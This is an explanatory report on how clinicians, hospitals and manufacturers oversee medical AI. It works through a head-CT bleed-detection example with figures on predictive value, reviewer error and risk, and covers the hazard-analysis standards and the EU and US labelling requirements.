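# Human oversight of medical AI in use: what the documents ask of clinicians, and whether it works

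## What human oversight means in medicine

Human oversight of medical AI is the ability and duty of people to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while a hospital or clinic uses it on patients. Most medical AI comes with some form of human check. For example, a radiologist looks at the scan the software flagged, a doctor reads the note a language model drafted, and someone at the hospital is responsible for noticing when the software gets worse. Manufacturers rely on this oversight in their safety analyses, as do regulators and hospitals in their own work.

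Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. On this view, a clinician's signature on a report is weak evidence of effective oversight. They also warn against making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

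### The systems in use

Most medical AI products that have gone through a regulator are image-reading software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. By December 2025 radiology accounted for 1,039 of them, nearly 80%, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The list is growing quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gives a total of about 1,450 in June 2026, and Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) puts it above 1,600 by September. Some of the image-reading software marks suspicious spots on an image, some also estimates how likely a spot is to be cancer, and some only tells clinicians which scans look urgent. Most of the detection and diagnosis products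 support a clinician's decision and do not make the primary diagnosis, according to RAPS's regulatory handbook *From X-Rays to AI*.

Risk alerts use data from the electronic health record. For example, the software estimates the chance that a patient on a ward is developing sepsis and warns staff when the estimate passes a threshold.

Language-model assistants draft replies to patients' messages, summarise charts and in some places hold routine conversations with patients. Note-writing tools draft the record of a consultation for the doctor to sign. Much of this falls outside device regulation. The trade publication MedTech Dive, reporting on the FDA's first digital health advisory committee meeting in 2024, named writing clinical notes as a use that the agency does not regulate. The Congressional Research Service found no sign by June 2026 that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device,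 and MedTech Dive still counted none in September. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, names one exception, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The sources may disagree about what counts as a generative AI device, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. More such products are coming. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that its software for drafting radiology reports had received that status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

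When no regulator has examined a note-writing tool, the doctor who reads the draft before signing it may be the patient's main safeguard.

### Manufacturer, deployer, operator

Suppose a company sells software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and alerts a radiologist when it finds some. The company is the manufacturer (the "provider" in European law) and is legally responsible for the product. The hospital that installs the software and uses it under its own authority is the deployer. The radiologist who works with the alerts is the operator.

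European law divides the duties of oversight in the same way. As Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains, the manufacturer must build interfaces and write instructions that let people understand the output and override it, and the hospital must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so.

A clinician using an AI system cannot inspect its training data or change an update, and usually cannot detect drift, which is a change in the system's performance after deployment because patients, equipment, practice or the model changed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) therefore makes developers responsible for defining the intended use (what the product is for, on whom, by whom and in what setting), documenting the product's limits and validating updates. Healthcare organisations are responsible for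 evaluating the product locally, training staff, monitoring results and responding to incidents, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the individual patient. In a survey that the review cites, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

### Measuring accuracy: the CT example

How much work oversight involves depends on how often the software is wrong, and in which direction. Say the hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and 5% of the scans show a bleed. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) defines sensitivity as the probability that a test is positive in patients who have the condition, and specificity as the probability that it is negative in patients who don't. Give the CT tool a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, and a year looks like this:

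| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 760 | 1,210 |
| No alert | 50 | 8,740 | 8,790 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 450 out of 1,210, or about 37%. The tool classifies 92% of all scans correctly, but nearly two out of three alerts that reach the radiologist are false. This happens because bleeds are rare, not because the software is faulty. Scans without a bleed are 19 times as common as scans with one, so even a small rate of false alarms among them produces more false alerts than true ones.

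So a tool's positive predictive value depends on where it is used. In a clinic where 1% of scans show a bleed, the same software produces 90 true alerts and 792 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 10%. A radiologist there might well start to ignore its alerts.

Of the scans without an alert, 99.4% are clear, but 50 contain missed bleeds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, cautions against using a negative AI result alone to rule out an important finding, because the percentage of negative results that are correct depends on how rare the disease is and can be high even when the AI has poor sensitivity for subtle abnormalities.

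### Forms of oversight

Most people probably picture case review, in which a person checks the AI's output for an individual patient before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the output or override it by rejecting or changing it. In radiology, this mostly means that radiologists edit AI output before it enters the official record, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026). *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the common term "human-in-the-loop" for case review and "human-on-the-loop" for software that acts first while staff look at selected cases afterwards. The FDA sketched a related scale for generative AI in August 2026. As *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes it, the scale runs from output that directs nobody, to output that directs an action, to software that acts under a professional's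 supervision, to software that acts alone.

When AI is used as a second reader, the clinician interprets the image unaided and only then sees the software's marks. The FDA distinguishes this from concurrent reading, in which the marks are available at any time. The difference matters for oversight because a clinician who has already formed an opinion can compare the marks with it.

Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and an AI "second reader" can either add to those two or replace one of them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the report of the GEMINI study, describes the additive version. Two people read each mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall the woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior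 readers looked at it again with the suspicious regions marked. The ARIES study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025), tested the replacement version on past mammograms. The AI counted as the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's, and only mismatches went to another person. This saves a great deal of reading, but if the first reader and the AI both miss a cancer, no second person checks the mammogram.

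AI used for triage determines what clinicians look at first. The US regulation for radiological triage software, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits the software to notifying clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. The software may not point to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every patient. A letter from the FDA (2020) places a real product, CuraRad-ICH, in this class, and the invented CT tool belongs there too. Under this rule, a radiologist still reads the 50 scans whose bleeds the tool missed, but perhaps a little later than before, because 760 false alerts went ahead of other scans.

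Some documents also use "triage" more loosely, to cover systems without this protection. FDA guidance on detection software uses "computer-triage" for systems that reduce or eliminate some part of the care that a clinician now provides. Likewise, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of thirteen publications, includes designs in which AI triage decides how many humans, if any, read a mammogram. A hospital considering "triage" software needs to ask whether it only changes the order in which clinicians read cases or also removes some cases from their queue.

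These arrangements are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found AI most consistent as a supervised second reader or triage tool. However, 18 of the 21 studies behind that finding were retrospective, and none assessed patient outcomes.

In performance monitoring, people or software track results across many patients over weeks or months to detect failure or decline that no single case would reveal. If the CT tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 50 more bleeds a year, about one a week. Those misses would be spread across a department's radiologists, so any one of them would find the change very hard to notice. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign this monitoring to other people, such as a clinical safety officer who watches for drift and a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses.

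Monitoring a model's accuracy is harder when its alerts change what happens to patients. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment and the patient never gets sepsis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a useful alert can therefore appear to lose accuracy, so a hospital has to work out whether the model got worse or care improved. The CT tool is easier to monitor in this respect because an alert doesn't change whether the scan shows a bleed.

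Finally, somebody needs the power to switch the system off. This differs from an override, which affects only one patient. In Gaube and colleagues' head-CT example, which is similar to the one above, the radiologist changes a single report, a governance committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and tells the vendor. Guidance for hospitals in *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls for both the authority and the technical means to turn a system off. The gastroenterology review adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely without the system, which gets harder once a department has arranged its staffing around it.

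### From design to retirement

Much of human oversight depends on how the manufacturer designs the tool. The manufacturer decides whether the CT tool marks the image or only sends an alert, and where to set the threshold that trades missed bleeds against false alarms. A radiologist can't review information that the interface doesn't show.

Before the tool goes live, the hospital can run it silently. The software processes real scans and logs its output, which staff compare with the confirmed findings, but nobody treating patients sees it. This is the best time to find out that local sensitivity is 80% or that the department would receive twice the expected number of alerts, because the hospital can still have the threshold changed or decide not to deploy the tool.

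Case review, second reading and triage are part of routine use and apply to each patient. Performance monitoring starts at the same time and should continue while the tool is in service, partly because the product may change. The Congressional Research Service notes that US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same, while manufacturers of AI-enabled devices expect to modify theirs. The hospital may need the off switch to suspend the tool temporarily, from the first day onwards, and later to retire it. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that these arrangements are not successive steps towards full automation, and that for many uses review by a person may remain the right long-term choice.

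### When review lowers the error rate

It is tempting to assume that adding a human check can only help. But reviewers make two kinds of change: they correct wrong outputs, and they sometimes spoil right ones. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the probability that the reviewer corrects an error, and *w* the probability that the reviewer turns a correct output into a wrong one. After review, the error rate is

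**e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w**

where the left-hand term counts the AI's errors that got past the reviewer and the right-hand term counts the errors that the reviewer introduced. This is lower than *e* only if **e·d > (1 − e)·w**.

If an AI with a 5% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors leaves 25. If the reviewer also changes 3% of the correct outputs to wrong ones, this adds 28.5 errors, and the final error rate is 5.35%, which is worse than with no review. If the reviewer does this to only 1% of the correct outputs, the final rate is 3.45%. Review reduces errors in this example only if the reviewer makes fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs wrong.

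The condition gets stricter as the AI improves. At an error rate of 5%, *d* has to be more than 19 times *w*, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. At 1%, it has to be more than 99 times *w*. A reviewer whose *d* and *w* stay the same could therefore be useful with one model and do net harm with a more accurate one.

Spoiled outputs seem to be a real problem. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where the two disagreed, the human was wrong and the AI was right. The study compares answers rather than edits, so it doesn't measure *w* directly. Still, if the human answer had replaced the AI's in every disagreement, the gains would have barely exceeded the losses.

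Hospitals usually don't know *d* or *w* for their own staff. A log full of accepted outputs may mean that the AI is accurate or that staff aren't checking it closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, lowers *d*, but the log can't show this. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to establish independently whether the outputs were correct.

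The formula also simplifies by treating every output as either right or wrong, assuming that someone reviews them all, and leaving out the time this takes. It holds *d* and *w* constant, but the bleeds that software misses may well be faint ones that people miss too, in which case *d* would be lowest where it matters most.

The assumption that all errors are equally serious is probably the most harmful one. If a reviewer rechecked the CT tool's 8,790 scans without an alert, they might find half of the 50 missed bleeds and wrongly raise the alarm on 1% of the clear scans. Total errors in this group would rise from 50 to about 112, so by the formula the review would have failed, but most clinicians would accept about 87 new false alarms to find 25 bleeds. A hospital that cares about the difference can weight the errors or calculate missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

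The comparison here is also between reviewed and unreviewed AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how its radiologists perform without it, but the formula does not include that number.

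## Hazard analysis: how a human check becomes a safety measure

Before a company can sell the CT tool, it has to work out how the tool could hurt a patient and what will prevent this. Part of its answer will probably be that a radiologist looks at every scan anyway. Once the company counts this as a safety measure, it needs to know how much protection the radiologist provides.

Medical device companies do this work under ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), the international standard for managing device risks. The standard sets out a process but doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. A company's top management sets the policy on which risks are acceptable, and the company writes the resulting criteria into a plan at the start, so that they are harder to adjust later to suit the results.

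### From hazard to harm

The analysis starts from the intended use. For the CT tool, this might be to alert hospital radiologists to adult head scans that may show a bleed, so that they read those scans sooner. The company also has to list reasonably foreseeable misuse, which van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022) as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. An obvious entry would be a tired radiologist taking the lack of an alert as evidence that a scan is clear.

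A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a bleed that the software does not flag. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, such as when a patient with an unflagged bleed waits while the radiologist reads twenty flagged scans. Harm is the injury, such as brain damage from delayed treatment. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and companies should assess each as a separate risk. For example, the missing alert might also lead the radiologist to read the scan less carefully and overlook the bleed, a risk that reading the scan sooner would not reduce.

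Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. The standard lets companies split the probability in two:

**P = P1 × P2**

where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Of the hospital's 10,000 scans a year, 50 show a bleed that the software misses. If all 50 move down the queue, P1 is 0.5%. Suppose that 10% of these delays harm the patient. P is then 0.05% per scan, and the hospital should expect 5 harmed patients a year. (The 10% is invented. A real company would need clinical data on what delays do to patients.) The 450 bleeds that the tool moves up the queue count as a benefit, which the company weighs later.

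If 5 patients a year is more than the company's criteria allow, the company has to add risk controls. It must then verify that it has put each control in place and, separately, that the control works. If the control is a human check, the company can put it in place by printing an instruction in the manual, but it can show that the check works only from how radiologists behave.

The risk that remains after risk controls is called the residual risk. If it is still too high and further control isn't practicable, the company can argue that the benefits outweigh it. If that argument fails, the company has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

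The company also has to judge all the residual risks together. This can go wrong when a single control covers two independent risks, to take one of van Vroonhoven's examples. Review by a clinician is often such a control. The same radiologist may be the listed safeguard against missed bleeds, false alarms, poor image quality and gradual drift, so if the radiologist is distracted one night, all four protections are weaker.

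After the product goes on sale, the company must actively collect information about its use and revisit the analysis when an estimate proves wrong. If hospitals report 100 missed bleeds a year where the company had assumed 50, P1 has doubled and the old conclusion no longer holds.

### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 and EU device law, in Annex I of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), require manufacturers to prioritise controls in the same order. Safer design comes first, then protective measures, including alarms, and last information for safety, meaning warnings, instructions and, where appropriate, training.

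For the CT tool, safer design could mean a lower alert threshold. If this raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%, the tool would miss 25 bleeds, and the expected number of harmed patients would fall from 5 to 2.5. The lower threshold would also produce more false alerts, so the bleeds the tool still missed might wait longer and P2 might rise. The standard requires companies to check for such side effects. A protective measure could be a timer that moves any unread scan to the top of the list after 45 minutes. Information for safety could be an instruction in the manual for radiologists to read unflagged scans within an hour.

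*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* describes a more ambitious example of safer design. Researchers working on an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis defined some obviously dangerous decisions and changed the model's training reward to discourage them. The modified model was 12% less likely than human clinicians to suggest those decisions, without a significant loss in performance. This kind of design change can reduce the amount of dangerous advice that reviewers have to catch.

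A warning ranks lowest because it doesn't change the device. It works only if the operator reads it, remembers it months later, recognises the situation it describes and has time to act. The timer doesn't depend on memory, although somebody still has to read the scan it moves up. The lower threshold reduces the number of missed bleeds whatever the radiologist does.

This ranking does not list clinician review separately, so where the review falls depends on how the manufacturer brings it about. If the manual only tells the radiologist to check, the check relies on information for safety, but if the software hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, the check is part of the design. I think a company that says "the clinician remains in control" should be able to say which of these it means.

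### How much credit a warning can claim

For a while, European manufacturers had reason to think that they couldn't count instructions as a safety measure, because an annex to the 2012 European version of the standard told them not to attribute any additional risk reduction to information given to users. According to the Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information*, the annex confused lists of residual risks with instructions. A statement such as "the software may miss small bleeds" is like the list of side effects in a medicine leaflet. It may help a hospital decide whether to use the product, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do, so the manufacturer can't count it as reducing risk. An instruction such as "Read every unflagged scan within an hour" asks for an action that lowers the risk, so the manufacturer may count it, but must still prove that it works, usually with a usability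 test.

The current texts fit this reading. Van Vroonhoven draws the same distinction and finds no conflict between the 2019 edition and the risk management requirements of EU device law. The EU regulation lists information for safety among the controls, and a separate sentence requires manufacturers to tell users about residual risks.

ISO 14971 and EU law still differ on when a company may stop reducing a risk. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that, under the standard, the company's own criteria determine whether a risk needs reducing. EU law requires companies to reduce risks as far as possible, so they should keep adding controls until no further control helps or the balance of benefit and risk gets worse. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* adds that companies using ISO 14971 for the EU market must set criteria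 that comply with the EU's safety requirements. A company selling the CT tool in the EU therefore couldn't leave out a useful timer just because an instruction already brought the risk below its own threshold.

### What the one-hour rule is worth

Suppose reading unflagged scans within an hour lowers P2 from 10% to 2%. The expected number of harmed patients then falls from 5 a year to 1, and the manufacturer might record that the rule prevents four out of five injuries.

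This assumes that radiologists always follow the rule. If they follow it 80% of the time, 40 of the 50 missed bleeds carry a 2% risk, which gives 0.8 harmed patients, and the other 10 carry the old 10% risk, which gives 1.0. The total is 1.8. More generally, if *c* is the proportion of cases in which radiologists follow the rule, the expected number of harmed patients is

**5 − 4c**

At 80% compliance, more than half of the remaining harm comes from the 20% of cases in which nobody followed the rule. Raising compliance to 90% would reduce the total to 1.4. Halving the risk for patients whose scans the radiologists read on time would have the same effect, but is probably much harder.

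Even 1.8 may be too low, because radiologists are most likely to break the rule when the queue is long, which is also when delays are worst. Suppose the 10% average combines a 20% risk on the busiest shifts, which account for a fifth of the missed bleeds, with a 7.5% risk the rest of the time. If radiologists follow the rule except on the busiest shifts, compliance is still 80%, but the expected number of harmed patients rises to 2.8.

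So the risk reduction credited to a human control depends on measured compliance, and on when people fail to comply. Compliance with the one-hour rule is fairly easy to measure, since hospital systems usually record when a scan arrives and when someone opens it. Case review is harder to measure, because the manufacturer needs to know *d*, the share of errors that reviewers correct.

### Testing what operators do

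Companies examine human behaviour through usability engineering, under a separate standard, IEC 62366-1. Its central concept is use error, which is an action or failure to act that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A radiologist who doesn't notice that unflagged scans are piling up has made a use error.

A harder case is a radiologist who knows the rule but skips the check because a trauma patient has just arrived. IEC 62366-1 gives intentional disregard of information for safety as an example of abnormal use, which it treats as beyond what the user interface can reasonably control. The manufacturer must still consider controls outside the interface. But a company that classifies skipped checks as abnormal use could leave them out of its usability tests, even though they may well be the main way the control fails on a busy ward.

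The FDA recommends a use-related risk analysis, a table that covers every task a user performs with the device. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, present its columns. For the one-hour rule, a manufacturer might fill them in like this:

| Column | Entry for the CT tool |
|---|---|
| User task | Read each unflagged scan within an hour |
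| Possible use error | Radiologist keeps reading flagged scans and leaves the others |
| Hazardous situation | Patient with an unflagged bleed waits |
| Potential harm | Brain damage or death |
| Severity | Critical or fatal |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | Timer that moves overdue scans up; written instruction |
| Validation method | Simulated reading session with a long queue |

A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Manufacturers are expected to test such tasks with representative users. The FDA revised its main guidance on this in August 2026, for the first time since 2016. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the changes mostly align the terminology with ISO 14971 and leave the agency's core expectations unchanged.

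A companion guidance, in force since 1 August 2026, covers how much of this work a manufacturer should submit. In one example, a manufacturer changes the detection algorithm in software that finds lesions in the gut, but not the interface, users, training or labelling. The FDA then asks only for a short conclusion and summary, with no new test data. This makes more sense for buttons and menus than for oversight, because the algorithm's errors are part of what the operator has to deal with. A new version might miss fewer lesions, but those it misses might be subtler, and operators who got used to its accuracy might look less carefully. At the FDA's town hall on the guidance, Fiala stressed that the categories determine what companies submit, not what testing they should do. It is therefore largely left to the manufacturer to check whether operators still catch the new version's mistakes.

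In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency addresses the problem more directly. It asks manufacturers to analyse over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias (Henry and Forton, *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, 2026). The maker of a sepsis alert, for instance, should test whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is. In some cases, the manufacturer might also need to compare clinicians using the AI with clinicians using a similar device without it.

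A simulated usability test can show that radiologists understand the one-hour rule and are able to follow it, but it can't easily show how often they will follow it at three in the morning, months after the training, when nobody is watching.

### Guidance written for AI

ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices, so standards bodies have written supplements specific to AI. From 2023 the main one was AAMI TIR34971, published in Britain as BS 34971. In June 2026 ISO published a successor, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), which explains how to apply the ISO 14971 process to machine learning and adds no new requirements.

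The final draft of the ISO document describes human oversight as critical for devices that can choose and carry out a treatment with little or no user action. It also recommends that the risk management team include people who know the clinical workflow and people trained in usability. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the draft's table of example hazards, which includes overtrust, and its scale of six levels of autonomy. NSF mainly complains that the draft tells manufacturers what to worry about but rarely how to measure it. Manufacturers who include overtrust in their analysis, for example, will have to find the number for the CT calculation elsewhere.

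The document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary hard to draw, since such models are also machine learning and some products use them as ordinary classifiers. The exclusion is especially unfortunate for oversight, because software that drafts a radiology report relies heavily on a clinician to read the draft, and the document does not help its manufacturer estimate how well that check works.

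CEN-CENELEC has also drafted a European standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, intended to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Much of its structure comes from ISO 14971, including a hierarchy of risk controls, but it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If the CT tool missed more bleeds in one ethnic group than in others, for example, a manufacturer might have to treat this as possible discrimination as well as a clinical risk. The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels, and it refers to a separate draft, prEN 18229-1, for human oversight.

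### The clinician as a controller

The chain from hazard to harm is easier to apply when something breaks than when the software performs as specified, the radiologist behaves sensibly and a patient still comes to harm. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead starts with controllers, which may be people or machines. A controller acts on a picture of the situation and updates that picture using feedback. The analyst asks which actions could be dangerous, and then why a reasonable controller might take them.

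In the CT example, the radiologist's action is to read the scan. Using STPA, the analyst considers what happens if the radiologist doesn't read it, reads it wrongly, reads it too late or stops too soon, and then asks why each might happen. Only about one unflagged scan in 176 contains a bleed, so a radiologist could conclude from daily experience that unflagged scans are safe. If a missed bleed comes to light two days later on another ward, the radiologist may never hear about it. The analysis therefore suggests telling radiologists about bleeds found later in scans they had read or delayed, a control that a warning in the manual would not provide.

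In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) carried out such an analysis for diagnostic AI in general. They modelled the clinician as a human controller who runs the system, requests clarification, verifies its output and makes the final decision. They modelled the software as an automated controller with a module that explains its diagnoses. They identified 12 unsafe control actions, including a clinician not adequately verifying the output and a clinician disregarding the AI entirely, and traced these to 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the clinician misreads the software's explanation because, although technically correct, it doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case.

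Hagiwara and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 focuses on risks that lead directly to patient harm and does not fully capture these interactions. This seems a little unfair, because the standard covers foreseeable misuse and leaves companies free to use STPA to find hazards. But a company could complete the usual hazard table without asking what the clinician believes about the software, whereas that question is hard to avoid with STPA.

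Their proposed remedy has less support than their analysis. They built a prototype that warns clinicians when different methods of explaining the AI's output disagree, and tested the agreement on 40 images of skin lesions, without clinicians. Two methods that highlight regions of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, and the researchers treated 0.4 or less as low agreement. A warning based on that threshold would appear for almost every image, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The researchers' example of a case that deserves extra review scored 0.363, which is low by their threshold but well above the average if it measures the same overlap.

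Other teams have applied STPA to health software and machine learning. *System Safety for Health Information* (2025) used it on decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, arguing that voluntary user reports and a finite set of test cases cannot reveal every critical weakness. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tried it on three kinds of machine learning and found that it needed only a few adaptations. STPA does not produce probabilities. It can reveal that radiologists might leave unflagged scans too long, but finding out how often they do requires separate measurement.

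### Hazard logs in England

Under ISO 14971 the manufacturer does the hazard analysis, although the hospital decides how many radiologists work at night. England's National Health Service (NHS) has one standard for manufacturers of health IT, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, both must carry out a risk assessment. They record the results in a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the controls and the remaining risk. The standards cover health IT generally, so they can also apply to software that isn't regulated as a medical device.

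For the CT tool, the manufacturer might list a radiologist's review in its log as a control for missed bleeds. The hospital can then record in its own log who reads unflagged scans overnight, how long this takes and what happens when that person is called away. But if the manufacturer relies on the hospital's radiologists and the hospital relies on the manufacturer's testing, both logs may look complete even though nobody has measured how well the tool and the radiologists work together.

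The format of the log adds to the difficulty. NHS England's template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that users interpret these terms in many different ways. If the hospital assumes careful review when it estimates the initial risk, the risk looks low from the start and no one has a reason to ask whether the review is effective. Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers not to estimate a theoretical risk that leaves out a control which is always part of the device, but this doesn't apply to a radiologist, who is not part of the device and may be busy elsewhere.

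Both standards are under revision. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions, from 2018, do not adequately address AI. The review included 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which supported keeping the requirements mandatory. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live and considered the current means of enforcement insufficient. A public consultation ran until 11 September 2026. Health and care bodies currently have a legal duty to "have regard to" the standards. Under changes to the law, future versions could require them to comply and could also bind IT suppliers.

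## What the instructions for use tell the operator

A radiologist can follow the one-hour rule only if someone has told them about it. Manufacturers pass on such rules in the instructions for use, the legally required document that explains how to use a device safely and what its limits are. Regulators prescribe its contents in some detail, but most of the required items describe the product rather than the job of the person who checks it.

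### European device law

Section 23.4 of Annex I to the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers everything from implants to software. Among other things, the European Parliament and Council require manufacturers to provide the following, where it applies to the device:

- the intended purpose, including patient groups, contraindications and intended users
- the expected clinical benefits and the device's performance characteristics
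- residual risks
- any special training, qualifications or facilities that users need
- how to check that the device is properly installed and ready to work safely
- what to do if it malfunctions, or if its performance changes in a way that may affect safety
- minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security
- the date of issue or latest revision
- a notice asking users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority

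The section doesn't mention reviewing or overriding software output. The one-hour rule would probably go under a general entry for warnings, precautions and "measures to be taken", which also covers magnetic fields and humidity. A manufacturer could therefore write an accurate manual that covers every item without making clear who reads the unflagged scans at night.

The entry on changes in performance does apply to drift. But a single radiologist is unlikely to notice a decline, so a useful instruction would have to name someone who sees the department's totals and give a figure at which that person should act.

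Manufacturers of devices in the two lowest main risk classes (I and IIa) may leave out the instructions if people can use the device safely without them. A company whose hazard analysis counts an instruction as a risk control can hardly claim this exemption.

Manufacturers may supply the instructions electronically under conditions set by a later EU regulation. A manufacturer with a website must also keep its safety information up to date there. Electronic instructions are easier to correct, but a radiologist who trained on last year's version may not know that anything has changed.

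### The AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, the annex that lists medical device law. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026, gives the minimum contents of the instructions:

- the provider's identity and contact details
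- the intended purpose, the accuracy that users can expect and the circumstances that may affect it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- where relevant, performance for specific groups of people, requirements for input data, and information that helps to explain and interpret the output
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
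- the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help people interpret the output
- computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance, including how often the system needs it and any software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

The entry for oversight measures is the main improvement on device law. If the manufacturer of the CT tool relies on the one-hour rule as an oversight measure, the rule now clearly belongs in the instructions. The entry for logs is also useful, because a hospital needs logs to check whether anyone follows the rule.

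Article 13 requires a manufacturer to state accuracy metrics but doesn't specify which ones. The CT tool's manufacturer could correctly report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92% without mentioning that most of this hospital's alerts are false. A hospital could calculate this from its own case mix, but a radiologist reading the manual probably won't.

The two laws also require information for different readers. Device law requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, whereas Article 13 requires information that is comprehensible to the deployer, which for the CT tool is the hospital. A manufacturer could describe the oversight measures clearly to the hospital's IT and procurement staff in a document that radiologists never read. Under Article 26, the hospital must then choose and train the overseers.

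### US labelling rules

In the US, labelling includes the manual and other written material that comes with a device. For prescription devices, manufacturers must give directions that let a licensed practitioner "use a device safely and for the purposes for which it is intended".

The FDA's rule for radiological triage software is more specific. In the version that Innolitics reproduces, the labelling must describe the patients for whom the device is indicated, the intended user, and training that covers "appropriate use protocols". It must also explain how to operate the device, which scanners and images are compatible, and when the device may fail or perform below its expected level, and it must summarise the performance tests. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the summary includes diagnostic accuracy with a measure of statistical uncertainty,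 and evidence that triage works, such as how much sooner clinicians looked at prioritised images.

For software that helps diagnose suspected cancers, AGORA's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* also requires the labelling to include the intended reading protocol, which should tell the radiologist whether to form an opinion before looking at the software's marks. Few other labelling requirements directly concern how the human check works.

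The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more detailed. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, up from a lower-priority list in an earlier agenda. Even in the final version, its recommendations would not be binding.

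Under the draft, the FDA wants manufacturers to state that the device uses AI and explain what its output means, how to use it and how much of the work the device automates. They should also describe the data behind the model and report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for important subgroups of patients, sites and equipment. The agency asks for all known limitations, including some too minor for a formal warning. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a clinician may benefit from knowing this when the software suggests that diagnosis.

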